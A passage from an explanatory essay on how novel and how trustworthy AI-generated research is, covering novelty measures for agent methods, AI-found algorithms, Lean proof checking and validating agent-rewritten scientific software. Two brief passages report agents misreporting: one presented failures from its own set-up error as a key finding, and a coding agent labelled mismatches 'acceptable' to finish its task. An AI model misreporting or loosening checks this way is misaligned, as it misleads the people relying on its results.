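It would thus have been false to claim that the 48-multiplication scheme used the fewest multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices. It was new to the literature as the first scheme below 49 that works level by level for complex numbers. The improvement was modest: applied level by level to n-by-n matrices, the scheme takes about n^2.79 operations, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's, and theorists already knew of methods with an exponent of about 2.37. Multiplying complex numbers also takes more work than multiplying real numbers, so saving one multiplication helped little with real matrices until Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers from the scheme.

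### Counting the components that differ

This kind of investigation takes days and covers one method. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, found a way to compare hundreds. They describe every method for a task as a list of choices, one for each component. The distance between two methods is the number of components on which they differ, and an agent's method gets its distance from the closest human one:

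```
distance(agent's method) = the smallest value, over all human methods h, of
                           the number of components where
                           the agent's method and h differ
```

Suppose every published cell counter has four components, and the literature consists of three methods.

| Method | Reduce noise | Find cell pixels | Split touching cells | Discard debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
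| Published A | Median filter | One brightness threshold | Watershed | By size |
| Published B | Gaussian blur | Local thresholds | Watershed | By shape |
| Published C | None | Neural network | Fit ellipses | By size |
| **Agent's** | Gaussian blur | One brightness threshold | Watershed | By size |

The agent's counter differs from A in one component, from B in two and from C in three, so its distance is 1. It is a recombination because all four of its choices already appear in A or B.

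Suppose another agent copies A but splits touching cells in a way nobody has thought of. Its distance is also 1. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a new component from a routine swap, although Yang and colleagues separately record whether a choice is new. A third agent might train a neural network that computes a number directly from the image, without finding any cells. The four columns can't describe that program, so it falls outside the "design space".

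Yang and colleagues applied this to six machine-learning tasks: recognising bird species, labelling emotions in text, two problems on networks of linked items, and two kinds of time-series forecasting. They collected 327 human reference entries. Language models drafted the list of components for each task from the papers' code, and human experts corrected each list until they accepted it. Models then described each agent's program in the same terms, and experts checked a sample of these descriptions.

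The study tested six agents on each task, with and without a folder of the human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each configuration had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions.

In 10 of the 72 configurations, the agent equalled or beat the best human result. Eight of those were on the emotion task, and on three of the six tasks no agent managed it. The designs were mostly familiar:

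| Distance from the nearest human method | Share of the agents' methods |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same design) | 45.3% |
| 1 | 28.4% |
| 2 or more, but inside the design space | 23.1% |
| Outside the design space | 3.2% |

Of the methods, 73.7% differed from a human method in at most one component. Among the methods inside the space, 95.3% of the choices also appeared in the human methods.

The 3.2% counts only methods whose structure fell outside the space. If an agent invented a new way of doing an existing component's job, Yang and colleagues added it to the list of options, so the method still counted as inside the space. The 4.7% of choices that no human method had used is therefore a better guide to how often the agents invented a new part. It is still an upper limit, since an option missing from the 327 entries could easily appear in a paper on some other task.

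The people who build an agent can make its designs less familiar without changing the model. MLEvolve, a research system built to search through many programs, ran on GPT-5.5, as did Codex. Only 16.4% of MLEvolve's methods were within one component of a human design, compared with at least 68.1% for each of the other agents. But MLEvolve also had the worst average rank for performance. None of the 23 methods outside the design space ranked in the top quarter for its task. The one success further from human designs was the best weather forecaster from any agent, which differed from every human method in three components and beat the human record.

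The agents did little to find out what already existed. Five of the six could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods for the task in only 2 of their 60 configurations. When they had the folder of papers, they opened 5.4% of it. Many of the exact matches probably came from the models' training data. An agent that hasn't looked for earlier work has no basis for calling its method new, so someone else has to search.

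### Why another study found agents more novel than people

Bhushan and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They tested agents on ten past Kaggle competitions, each with between 877 and 3,747 scored programs shared by the public. For each agent's solution, a program retrieved the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 then rated from 0 to 4 how much the agent's approach differed from them. They rated medal-winning human programs, submitted after the competitions had ended, the same way.

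| Who wrote the solution | Average novelty (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| People, bronze medal | 0.293 |
| People, silver medal | 0.524 |
| People, gold medal | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B (a smaller open model) | 0.800 to 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 1.423 |

GPT-5's solutions scored almost twice as high for novelty as the gold medallists', but only 21.25% of its runs (17 of 80) did well enough to earn a medal. To check whether the agents' programs were simply irrelevant to the task, Bhushan and colleagues also scored programs written for a completely different competition. Those scored 2.39, so GPT-5's programs were much closer to human practice than arbitrary programs would be.

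The two studies can both be right, largely because they compare the agents with different things. Yang and colleagues used published research on the task, while Bhushan and colleagues used what competitors had shared on one website. Suppose a cell-counting competition receives 1,000 programs and none of them uses the watershed method. An agent that uses it would look original next to those programs, although the method is standard in image analysis textbooks.

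A model that judges a whole program can give a high score to an unusual mixture of familiar parts, whereas the component measure would not count that mixture as new. The model's ratings may also be less consistent. Yang and colleagues avoided asking a model to rate novelty because the answer can depend on the model, though they did use models to describe the programs. GPT-5's ratings of 300 solutions had a correlation of 0.73 with those of three people, but they were rating something simpler, whether a solution differed from the same agent's earlier attempts.

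*InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by agents, scores a solution's performance gain and its novelty separately, and treats novelty as important only when the gain is substantial. It defines novelty as the distance to the nearest known solution. According to Bhushan and colleagues, the benchmark lists only one to seven known solutions per task, and a list that short makes almost anything look new. If method C were the only published cell counter on the list, the agent's counter in the example above would have a distance of 3 instead of 1.

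The studies agree on performance. Bhushan and colleagues looked at 92 very novel solutions that performed badly. In 87% of cases the agent kept refining the same approach, and the typical gain was zero. In one run on diagnosing cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty score on its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

Newer models show some of the same habits. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and that none met the standard expected of an employee. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that slightly older models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable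 experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A search for prior art would have found no match for this finding, because it came from a mistake in the set-up.

### Three algorithms from autumn 2026

The best evidence that AI can invent methods comes from theoretical computer science, where some problems have been open for so long that experts have effectively done the prior-art search. If hundreds of people have looked for an algorithm with a certain property and failed, the first one found is new to the literature, though it can still consist mostly of old parts.

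#### Matrix multiplication

Strassen's work started a search for the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that describes how many operations it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The exponent must be at least 2, because the result has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2025 the best method had reached 2.371339. In early October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

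The proof uses the fact that a polynomial with *a* coefficients can be multiplied by one with *b* coefficients using only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications, rather than the *a* × *b* needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. To do this, one evaluates both polynomials at *a* + *b* − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point, and works out the coefficients of the product from the results. Theorists don't count multiplications by fixed constants here.

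OpenAI's proof uses one such multiplication to do the work of three. In the smallest case, *f* has two coefficients, f0 and f1, and three separate inputs (*p*, *q* and *r*) go into a polynomial *g* with four:

```
f = f0 + f1·z
g = p + ε·(q0·z + q1·z²) + r·z³

coefficients of f·g:
  1 :   f0·p
  z :   f1·p  +  ε·f0·q0
  z²:   ε·(f0·q1 + f1·q0)
  z³:   f0·r  +  ε·f1·q1
  z⁴:   f1·r
```

As the number ε shrinks towards zero, the first two and last two coefficients become the products of *f* with *p* and with *r*. These products leave a gap at z², and dividing the coefficient there by ε gives exactly f0·q1 + f1·q0. Computing these results separately would take six multiplications, but *f* × *g* takes five. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) shows that saving one multiplication in six, combined with other standard steps, gives an exponent below 2.695.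 Longer polynomials and a few more techniques lower it to 9/4.

OpenAI's proof combines old techniques with a step that appears to be new. Evaluating polynomials at points is an old technique, and researchers have used a vanishing ε in matrix multiplication since about 1980. The proof combines the savings using Strassen's framework from the 1980s. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, singles out the three-for-one step as OpenAI's construction and generalises it. Amanov and colleagues, who specialise in this area, credit the proof with "new ideas", but they also show that no combination of its ingredients can give anything below 9/4.

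People made the result more usable. OpenAI proved that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass gave an explicit algorithm that needs only whole-number arithmetic, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave another. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers, and Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field, meaning every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

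On November 24 OpenAI followed with a 111-page proof that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the best previous lower bounds had shown only that the task needs a constant multiple of n² operations, such as 2.5n², which leaves an exponent of 2 possible. The proof assistant Lean has checked the new exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was more surprised by this lower bound than by the value itself. He had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in the field.

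The method is new and its exponent is the best possible, but the method is not better in practice. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because the constants that the exponent leaves out are enormous. Even for matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is only about five times smaller than n^2.371, so those constants outweigh the gain.

#### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds this tree in linear time without making random choices. Linear time means that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

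Earlier algorithms came very close. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that a randomised linear-time algorithm already existed, and that the best one without randomness was slower only by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network that could exist. The problem had still been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on it.

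Khanna and his co-authors write that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they carefully verified the result, then simplified and clarified it.

In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem and proved that it was as fast as any algorithm that only compares the costs of links can be, up to a constant factor. They could not determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, as the classic form of the problem requires, then the 2002 algorithm also runs in linear time. The new paper would then contain a second optimal algorithm and the first proof that either is linear. Someone who already had the 2002 program would learn that it runs in linear time, but might not gain any speed by switching to the new one.

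#### Linear programming

Companies use linear programming every day to find the best plan under constraints that are all simple sums, such as the most profitable mix of products from limited labour and materials. The oldest standard algorithm, the simplex method, is usually fast, but researchers have built examples on which its well-known versions take an exponential number of steps. Algorithms from 1979 onwards avoid this, but their step counts depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. A "strongly polynomial" algorithm would also avoid exponential growth, but its number of arithmetic steps would depend only on the number of variables and constraints. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale included the question of whether such an algorithm exists in a list of problems for the next century.

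OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm of this kind on November 24. Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that it settles one of the two big open problems in the field. That makes the algorithm new to the literature. Specialists would have to take it apart, as Amanov and colleagues did with matrix multiplication, to find out how many of its components are new. Its novelty doesn't show that it is faster than the simplex method on a real factory's problem, since an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee may run more slowly on ordinary problems.

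These three results are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only rearrange what they have read. But they don't show how often models invent something, because companies and researchers publish their successes. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, counted every method their agents submitted. Their agents also used earlier models, and had a day and ten submissions to beat records that people had built up over years.

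### Do people do anything different?

A common reply to findings like Yang and colleagues' is that people mostly recombine too. The history of matrix multiplication supports this. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method with an exponent of about 2.376 in 1990, and over the next 35 years leading researchers lowered that to 2.371 by refining the same family of methods. Bhushan and colleagues' figures also support it, since even gold medallists averaged below 1 on a scale that goes up to 4. However, the medallists' programs date from after the competitions, when everyone could study the winning entries and had good reason to copy them.

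Yang and colleagues' study can't test the reply, because it has no equivalent figure for people. The human methods define the design space, so each has a distance of zero. A fair comparison would put the 327 human entries in order of publication and measure each against only the earlier ones. If 45% of human methods also matched a predecessor exactly, the agents' figure would be unremarkable. The human figure would probably be lower, if only because journals and conferences ask for something new. The agents were asked only for a high score, and copying a good design is a sensible way to get one.

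The reply also can't be true of everything, since each component in the design space was new once. The important questions are how often a new component appears and whether it improves the result. There is some evidence that the best people differ from agents in this respect. Among the medal-winning programs that Bhushan and colleagues rated, average novelty rose from bronze to silver to gold. For the agents, a change of approach between attempts had almost no correlation with a change in performance. The same was nearly true of the ordinary competitors whose successive attempts they followed. The ability to pick out the new ideas that work may therefore separate the best people from everyone else, including the agents of 2025.

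## Choosing a check that fits the claim

Whether a method is new and whether it works are separate questions. To find out whether it works, a reviewer can start from what its makers claim and ask what result would show the claim to be false. People often run whichever test is easiest instead, and treat a pass as support for everything they want to say about the method.

### Five claims about one program

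Suppose an agent writes a program that reads a city's daily flu cases. It fits a curve to the counts, estimates how many people each patient infects (the reproduction number, R), and forecasts next week's cases. Its documentation could make any of these claims:

- The program always finds the curve with the smallest error. A single set of counts that another curve fits better would refute this.
- It gives the same answers as the program that the health department already uses. One disagreement larger than a rounding error would refute this.
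- It estimates R accurately. This is false if the estimates are far off in epidemics where R is known, which usually means simulated ones.
- It forecasts better than the department's program. Larger errors on weeks that neither program had seen would count against this.
- Closing schools slows flu, because the estimates of R fell after schools closed. This is a claim about nature, and it would be in trouble if R fell just as much in cities that kept their schools open.

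Passing one of these tests may provide no evidence for another claim. Suppose flu cases grow by 10% a day and each patient infects others exactly five days after being infected. R, the average number of people each patient infects, is then 1.1⁵, or about 1.61. If the agent's code wrongly uses three days, it calculates 1.1³, or about 1.33. Both versions forecast the same number of cases because both extend the 10% growth, so a forecasting test would never reveal the error, however many weeks it covered.

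The table below matches claims with checks. The costs are rough and assume that an agent writes the code.

| Claim | Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is correct for every input | Formal proof | The formal statement is true | Whether it is the intended statement, and whether the code follows the algorithm | Hours to weeks of computing, plus an expert to read the statement |
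| A new formula equals a known one | Exact identity, worked out in symbols | The two are equal for all values | Speed, rounding errors, usefulness | Seconds to hours |
| The program matches an older one | Agreement with a reference implementation | Same output on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and mistakes that both programs make | Minutes to days of computing |
| It estimates an unknown quantity well | Simulation with known answers | Accuracy on data like the simulated data | Whether real data are like that | Hours of computing, days of expert work |
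| It predicts better | Held-out data | Smaller errors on data of the same kind | Other places and later years | Minutes, plus the data set aside |
| It predicts better in real use | Prospective prediction | Smaller errors on outcomes that nobody knew yet | Other seasons, and why it works | Weeks to years of waiting |
| It finds something true of nature | Laboratory experiment | The effect occurs in the conditions tested | Whether it occurs elsewhere, for example in patients | Weeks to years, and a laboratory |

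Few scientific methods can be checked with an exact identity, but when one is available, it gives the most assurance for the effort of any check in the table. To check AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices, a computer expands the scheme's 48 products with letters in place of numbers and collects the terms. If the results match the usual formulas for the 16 entries of the product, the scheme is correct for every matrix it applies to.

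### Software without an answer key

Most tests need something to compare the output with to decide whether it is right. Software engineers call this a "test oracle". The technician's hand counts are the oracle for a cell counter. Ocean models have no complete oracle, because people write them to calculate currents they cannot work out by hand, and instruments measure the real ocean in only a small fraction of places. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, notes that scientific programs often have no perfect oracle. Many standard techniques for choosing test cases assume one, so they don't work for most of these programs.

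Scientists have found partial substitutes. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) lists comparisons with exact mathematical solutions, with experiments and with "pseudo-oracles", which are other programs for the same task. Modellers also rely on expert judgement. A pseudo-oracle helps only if the two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. A model can now easily write a program twice, but both versions may rest on the same misunderstanding of the problem.

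Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a correct output. The tester runs the program on an ordinary input, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, and runs the program again. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) expresses this as

```
f(g(X)) = h(f(X))
```

Here *f* is the program, *X* is the input, *g* is the change to the input, and *h* is the change that should follow in the output. For a motif finder, *g* could shuffle the order of the 500 stretches of DNA. The motifs should stay the same, so *h* leaves the output unchanged. If the motifs change, the program has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the right motifs.

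### Holding a mirror to an ocean model

Ocean models suit this kind of test because oceanographers know the symmetries of the physical system. One of them concerns the equator. Since the Earth rotates, moving water veers to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern. A steady wind towards the east therefore drives the upper ocean south at 30°N and north at 30°S. In the simplest case there is a formula for the flow, in cubic metres per second across each metre of width:

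```
northward flow = − wind stress / (water density × 2 × rotation rate × sin(latitude))

at 30°N:         − 0.1 / (1025 × 2 × 0.0000729 × 0.5)  =  − 1.34
at 30°S:         − 0.1 / (1025 × 2 × 0.0000729 × −0.5) =  + 1.34
```

A full model with real coastlines has no such formula, but the symmetry still holds. The tester can reflect the whole planet in the equator, including the coastlines, the seabed, the winds and the starting currents, and run the model again. The new currents should be a mirror image of the old ones. Here is what three versions of a program would give for the simple wind:

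| Version | Flow at 30°N | Flow at 30°S | Mirror test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.34 south | 1.34 north | Pass |
| Ignores the sign of the latitude | 1.34 south | 1.34 south | Fail |
| Leaves out the 2 in the formula | 2.68 south | 2.68 north | Pass |

The version that ignores the sign would look fine to anyone who studies only the North Atlantic, but the mirror test catches it. The version without the 2 doubles the flow everywhere and still passes the mirror test. Doubling the wind wouldn't reveal this error either, because the flow would double as it should, but comparing the result with the exact solution for the simple case would. Ocean eddies are chaotic, so tiny rounding differences grow over time, and the tester should compare short runs and allow a small tolerance.

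*Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) reports that testers typically use five to nine relations, and that the resources needed are proportional to the number of relations. If one run of a model takes a day, testing nine relations that each need one changed input takes ten days, including the original run. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) adds that finding the relations takes experienced domain experts, and that a failed test doesn't show which function contains the bug. An agent could suggest relations, but if it has misunderstood the physics, it may suggest one that its faulty program satisfies, so an expert still has to approve them.

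### What Lean verifies

A metamorphic test covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof can cover all of them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software among mathematicians for checking proofs this way. The user or an AI model writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any does not follow. Proofs can use Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

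Formal proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page proof that OpenAI verified in 17 hours. The estimate uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long. Even if it is ten times too high, the time saving is nearly 800-fold. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

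Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the user meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

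That mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since the proof will succeed. Suppose an agent claims to have proved that its sorting program is correct:

```
too weak:   for every list L, sort(L) is in increasing order
complete:   for every list L, sort(L) is in increasing order
            and contains the same items as L, the same number of times
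```

A program that always returns an empty list can satisfy a weak specification. For statistical methods, the gap between what is proved and what is needed is often in the assumptions. An agent may prove that an estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided that the observations are independent. That proof doesn't apply to data from patients who infected one another, because those observations are not independent.

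Some statements are short enough to check in a few minutes, while others depend on many definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

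The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independent checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. For most proofs, checking the statement is therefore a better use of a reader's time than checking the kernel.

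### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper is meant to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture itself. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November nobody had done this systematically for many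 of the papers, though the Xena post reported no reason to expect failures.

The proof checker Lean can catch sign errors because a wrong sign usually makes some step false, and Lean rejects false steps. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for Lean, because it was a single error and more than half of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code.

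The withdrawals also show why a reader has to check what a proof depends on. The release includes a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new papers in the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

### Fast on paper

Many of the manuscripts concern algorithms. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists one for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target. Its running time is proportional to at most 2^(0.49n), whereas the classic method from the 1970s takes about 2^(0.5n) steps. With 100 numbers, that reduces 2⁵⁰ steps to 2⁴⁹, which would halve the time if each step took equally long. As with matrix multiplication, the omitted constant factors could easily cancel the gain. A thousandfold gain requires about 1,000 numbers, but then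 even the faster algorithm needs about 2⁴⁹⁰ steps, more than any computer could ever complete.

A theorem can also guarantee something that users already have in practice. One of the October papers limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which lets some algorithms work without random choices. Leech and colleagues rate the result's practical value as "none", because the randomized versions are already fast.

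A proof that an algorithm is correct doesn't show that the code implementing it is correct. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle, and proving that it works is a textbook exercise. For years, the version in Java's standard library calculated the middle as (low + high) / 2. The proof assumed that numbers can be as large as necessary, but in a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store and become negative.

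Programmers can close this gap by proving theorems about the code itself. The engineers who did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code (Langley, 2026, *We have proof automation now*). Langley thinks language models could make such proofs far more practical, and tried them out by building a file decompressor in Lean. Someone still has to decide what the code should do. That is harder for an ocean model than for a decompressor, which has a published specification.

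### Where checks are cheap

Some fields have good, inexpensive checks. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that research on computer systems is one of them and therefore suits agents particularly well. To test a new way of scheduling jobs in a data centre, researchers run it on recorded workloads and measure the time or cost. They can use a simulator instead of a real data centre, and they can easily confirm that every job ran. The part of the code that changes is usually small enough for a person to read.

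They tried this on 11 tasks, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost no more than about $20. In one task, a job has to finish by a deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at 60% to 90% off, but can take them back at any moment, and every switch to another machine wastes time. The best published policy uses any available spare machine whenever the job is behind schedule. The evolved policy tracks how reliable the spare machines have been recently, and waits if they keep being taken back and there is time to spare. It saved 7% more on average than the published policy and met every deadline.

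These prices exclude the human work of setting up the problem, which typically took a few hours to a few days. They also exclude earlier work by other people. The deadline task, for example, used a simulator from the earlier paper, along with records of when cheap machines had been available. Researchers in a field without such resources have to create them first.

Cheng and colleagues expect less success when a change affects many parts of a system, when it is hard to tell whether two programs do the same thing, or when each test is slow. They suggest starting with a crude, fast test, then trying the candidates that pass in better simulators and finally on the real system.

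### Biology and climate science

In July 2026, Google DeepMind argued in *Conjecture Machines* that validation has become the bottleneck in science. Agents have made ideas easy to generate, but testing them still takes laboratories, money and time. The essay treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions and argues that the gap between generating ideas and testing them is widening in most other fields. Automated laboratories can help, but they are expensive and cells still need time to grow. The essay draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, and the company is investing in automated laboratories, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

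The argument is strong for claims about living things. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and Google's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs worked and neither of his did. Choosing the drugs was faster than testing them, which required a laboratory. A drug that works on cells may still fail in patients, and finding out requires a clinical trial.

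The same example suggests that agents could ease the bottleneck by picking better candidates, so that each success takes fewer experiments. Five drugs are far too few to show that agents pick better ones, but the number of ideas matters less if agents rank them well.

Mathematics is also less of an exception than the essay suggests. Thang Luong, one of the researchers interviewed, warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. The October release supports his warning, since the computer checked proofs much faster than people checked the statements.

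The argument about computer systems also applies to the parts of biology that process data. For example, a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors can be tested in hours on samples whose sequence is already known. The argument applies less well to combining single-cell data, where benchmark scores are only proxies for what biologists want to know. For a new drug, the last step in Cheng and colleagues' sequence is difficult. An engineer can try a scheduler on a few real machines and switch it off if it performs badly, but a trial in patients takes years and can harm people.

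In climate science, how well researchers can check a claim depends largely on how far ahead it forecasts. A program that forecasts the weather ten days ahead gets about 36 separate tests a year in every place it covers. One that forecasts the average climate of the next 30 years gets a single test, at the end of those 30 years. Researchers can test it on past decades, but they already knew that record when they built the program. Speeding up an existing climate model is much closer to Cheng and colleagues' tasks, because an agent can compare the fast version with the slow one within hours. But if the slow version gets clouds wrong, the fast one will too.

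## Checking that the code computes the right thing

When an agent finishes porting or writing a program, it usually reports that the code is complete and that all the tests pass. Someone then has to check whether the code does what it should. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes how eight teams checked their code after using coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software, mostly in biology.

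OpenAI published this field report in July 2026. Its employees coordinated the report and wrote or co-wrote three of the eight accounts, and the company sells one of the agents. Each team described its own finished project, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce every result, so the report can't show how often such projects fail. The teams' descriptions of their own mistakes are its most credible parts.

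The teams' experience suggests an order of work:

1. Decide how closely the results must agree, before seeing any.
2. Compare the new program with a trusted one.
3. Run it on simulated data for which the answer is known.
4. Run it on real data of realistic size.
5. Trace every remaining difference to its cause.
6. Check the checking code.

### Setting the limits first

Philip Ewels of Seqera used an agent to combine 15 quality-control tools for RNA sequencing into a program called RustQC. Most of the agent's mistakes were small differences from the original tools' numbers or formatting, and few were crashes. The agent nearly always detected these differences, but while trying to finish the task, it drifted from its instructions and called them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid". If people set limits on acceptable differences beforehand, neither they nor the agent can loosen them to fit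 the result.

How strict the limit should be depends on the software. Four of the projects show the range:

| Project | What the software does | What had to agree | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM | Simulates DNA sequencing data | The output files | Every byte |
| hifiasm | Assembles genomes | The order of the DNA fragments | Completely, apart from rounding |
| MHCflurry | Predicts which protein fragments immune cells can see | Predictions for 315 test cases | Small relative and absolute differences |
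| bayesm | Fits statistical models of people's choices | Average estimates | 0.25 standard deviations |

The MHCflurry team set limits on both relative and absolute differences because either one can be misleading on its own. If the correct value is 0.0001, an answer ten times too large still passes an absolute limit of 0.001. If the correct value is 0, any error exceeds a relative limit of 1%.

One program may also need different limits for different outputs. RustQC's *Combined Benchmark* reports that gene counts matched the original exactly for all 63,086 genes, the parameters of a fitted curve matched to at least ten digits, and an extrapolated curve stayed within 0.1%. A 0.1% limit for every output would have let through wrong gene counts, which have no reason to differ.

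### Comparing a rewrite with the original

STAR is a widely used program that finds where in the genome each RNA sequence, or "read", came from. It contains more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and its original developer no longer actively maintains it. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute and colleagues used Claude Code to rewrite it in Rust, and the new version is called rustar-aligner.

They ran both programs on 10,000 yeast reads. For each read, they compared the position, the details of the match, the confidence score, the number of possible locations, and whether paired reads fitted together properly. The programs agreed on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones, and neither placed a read that the other could not. These figures leave out differences where several locations fit equally well, because STAR picks one at random.

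This is close agreement, but experiments often contain tens of millions of reads. At the same rate, about 185,000 of 100 million single reads would differ. Yeast is also an easy test. STAR is designed especially for reads that span a gap where the cell has cut a piece out of the RNA, and few yeast genes have such gaps, whereas most human genes do.

In a post about responsible rewriting, Ewels argues that a rewrite that changes results is a different tool, and that the original's past validation doesn't apply to it. By that standard, rustar-aligner's users still need to know which differences remain.

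### When correct programs give different answers

Some programs give slightly different answers every time they run, even when the code is correct. One is bayesm, an R package that marketing researchers have used since 2005. It can estimate, for example, how much each person in a survey cares about the price of a camera.

The package uses Bayesian statistics. The user starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible value before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data produces a *posterior*, the probabilities afterwards. The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so a program called a *sampler* moves through the possible values at random and records thousands of them, visiting probable values more often. The average of the recorded values is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

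Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI used GPT-5.2 to rewrite bayesm in Rust. They told it to check its output against the original, then typed "continue" until it reported that it had finished. Guiding it took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

Their limit applied to the population means, the estimates for the average person:

```
gap = |new mean − original mean| / posterior standard deviation

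pass if no gap is above 0.25
```

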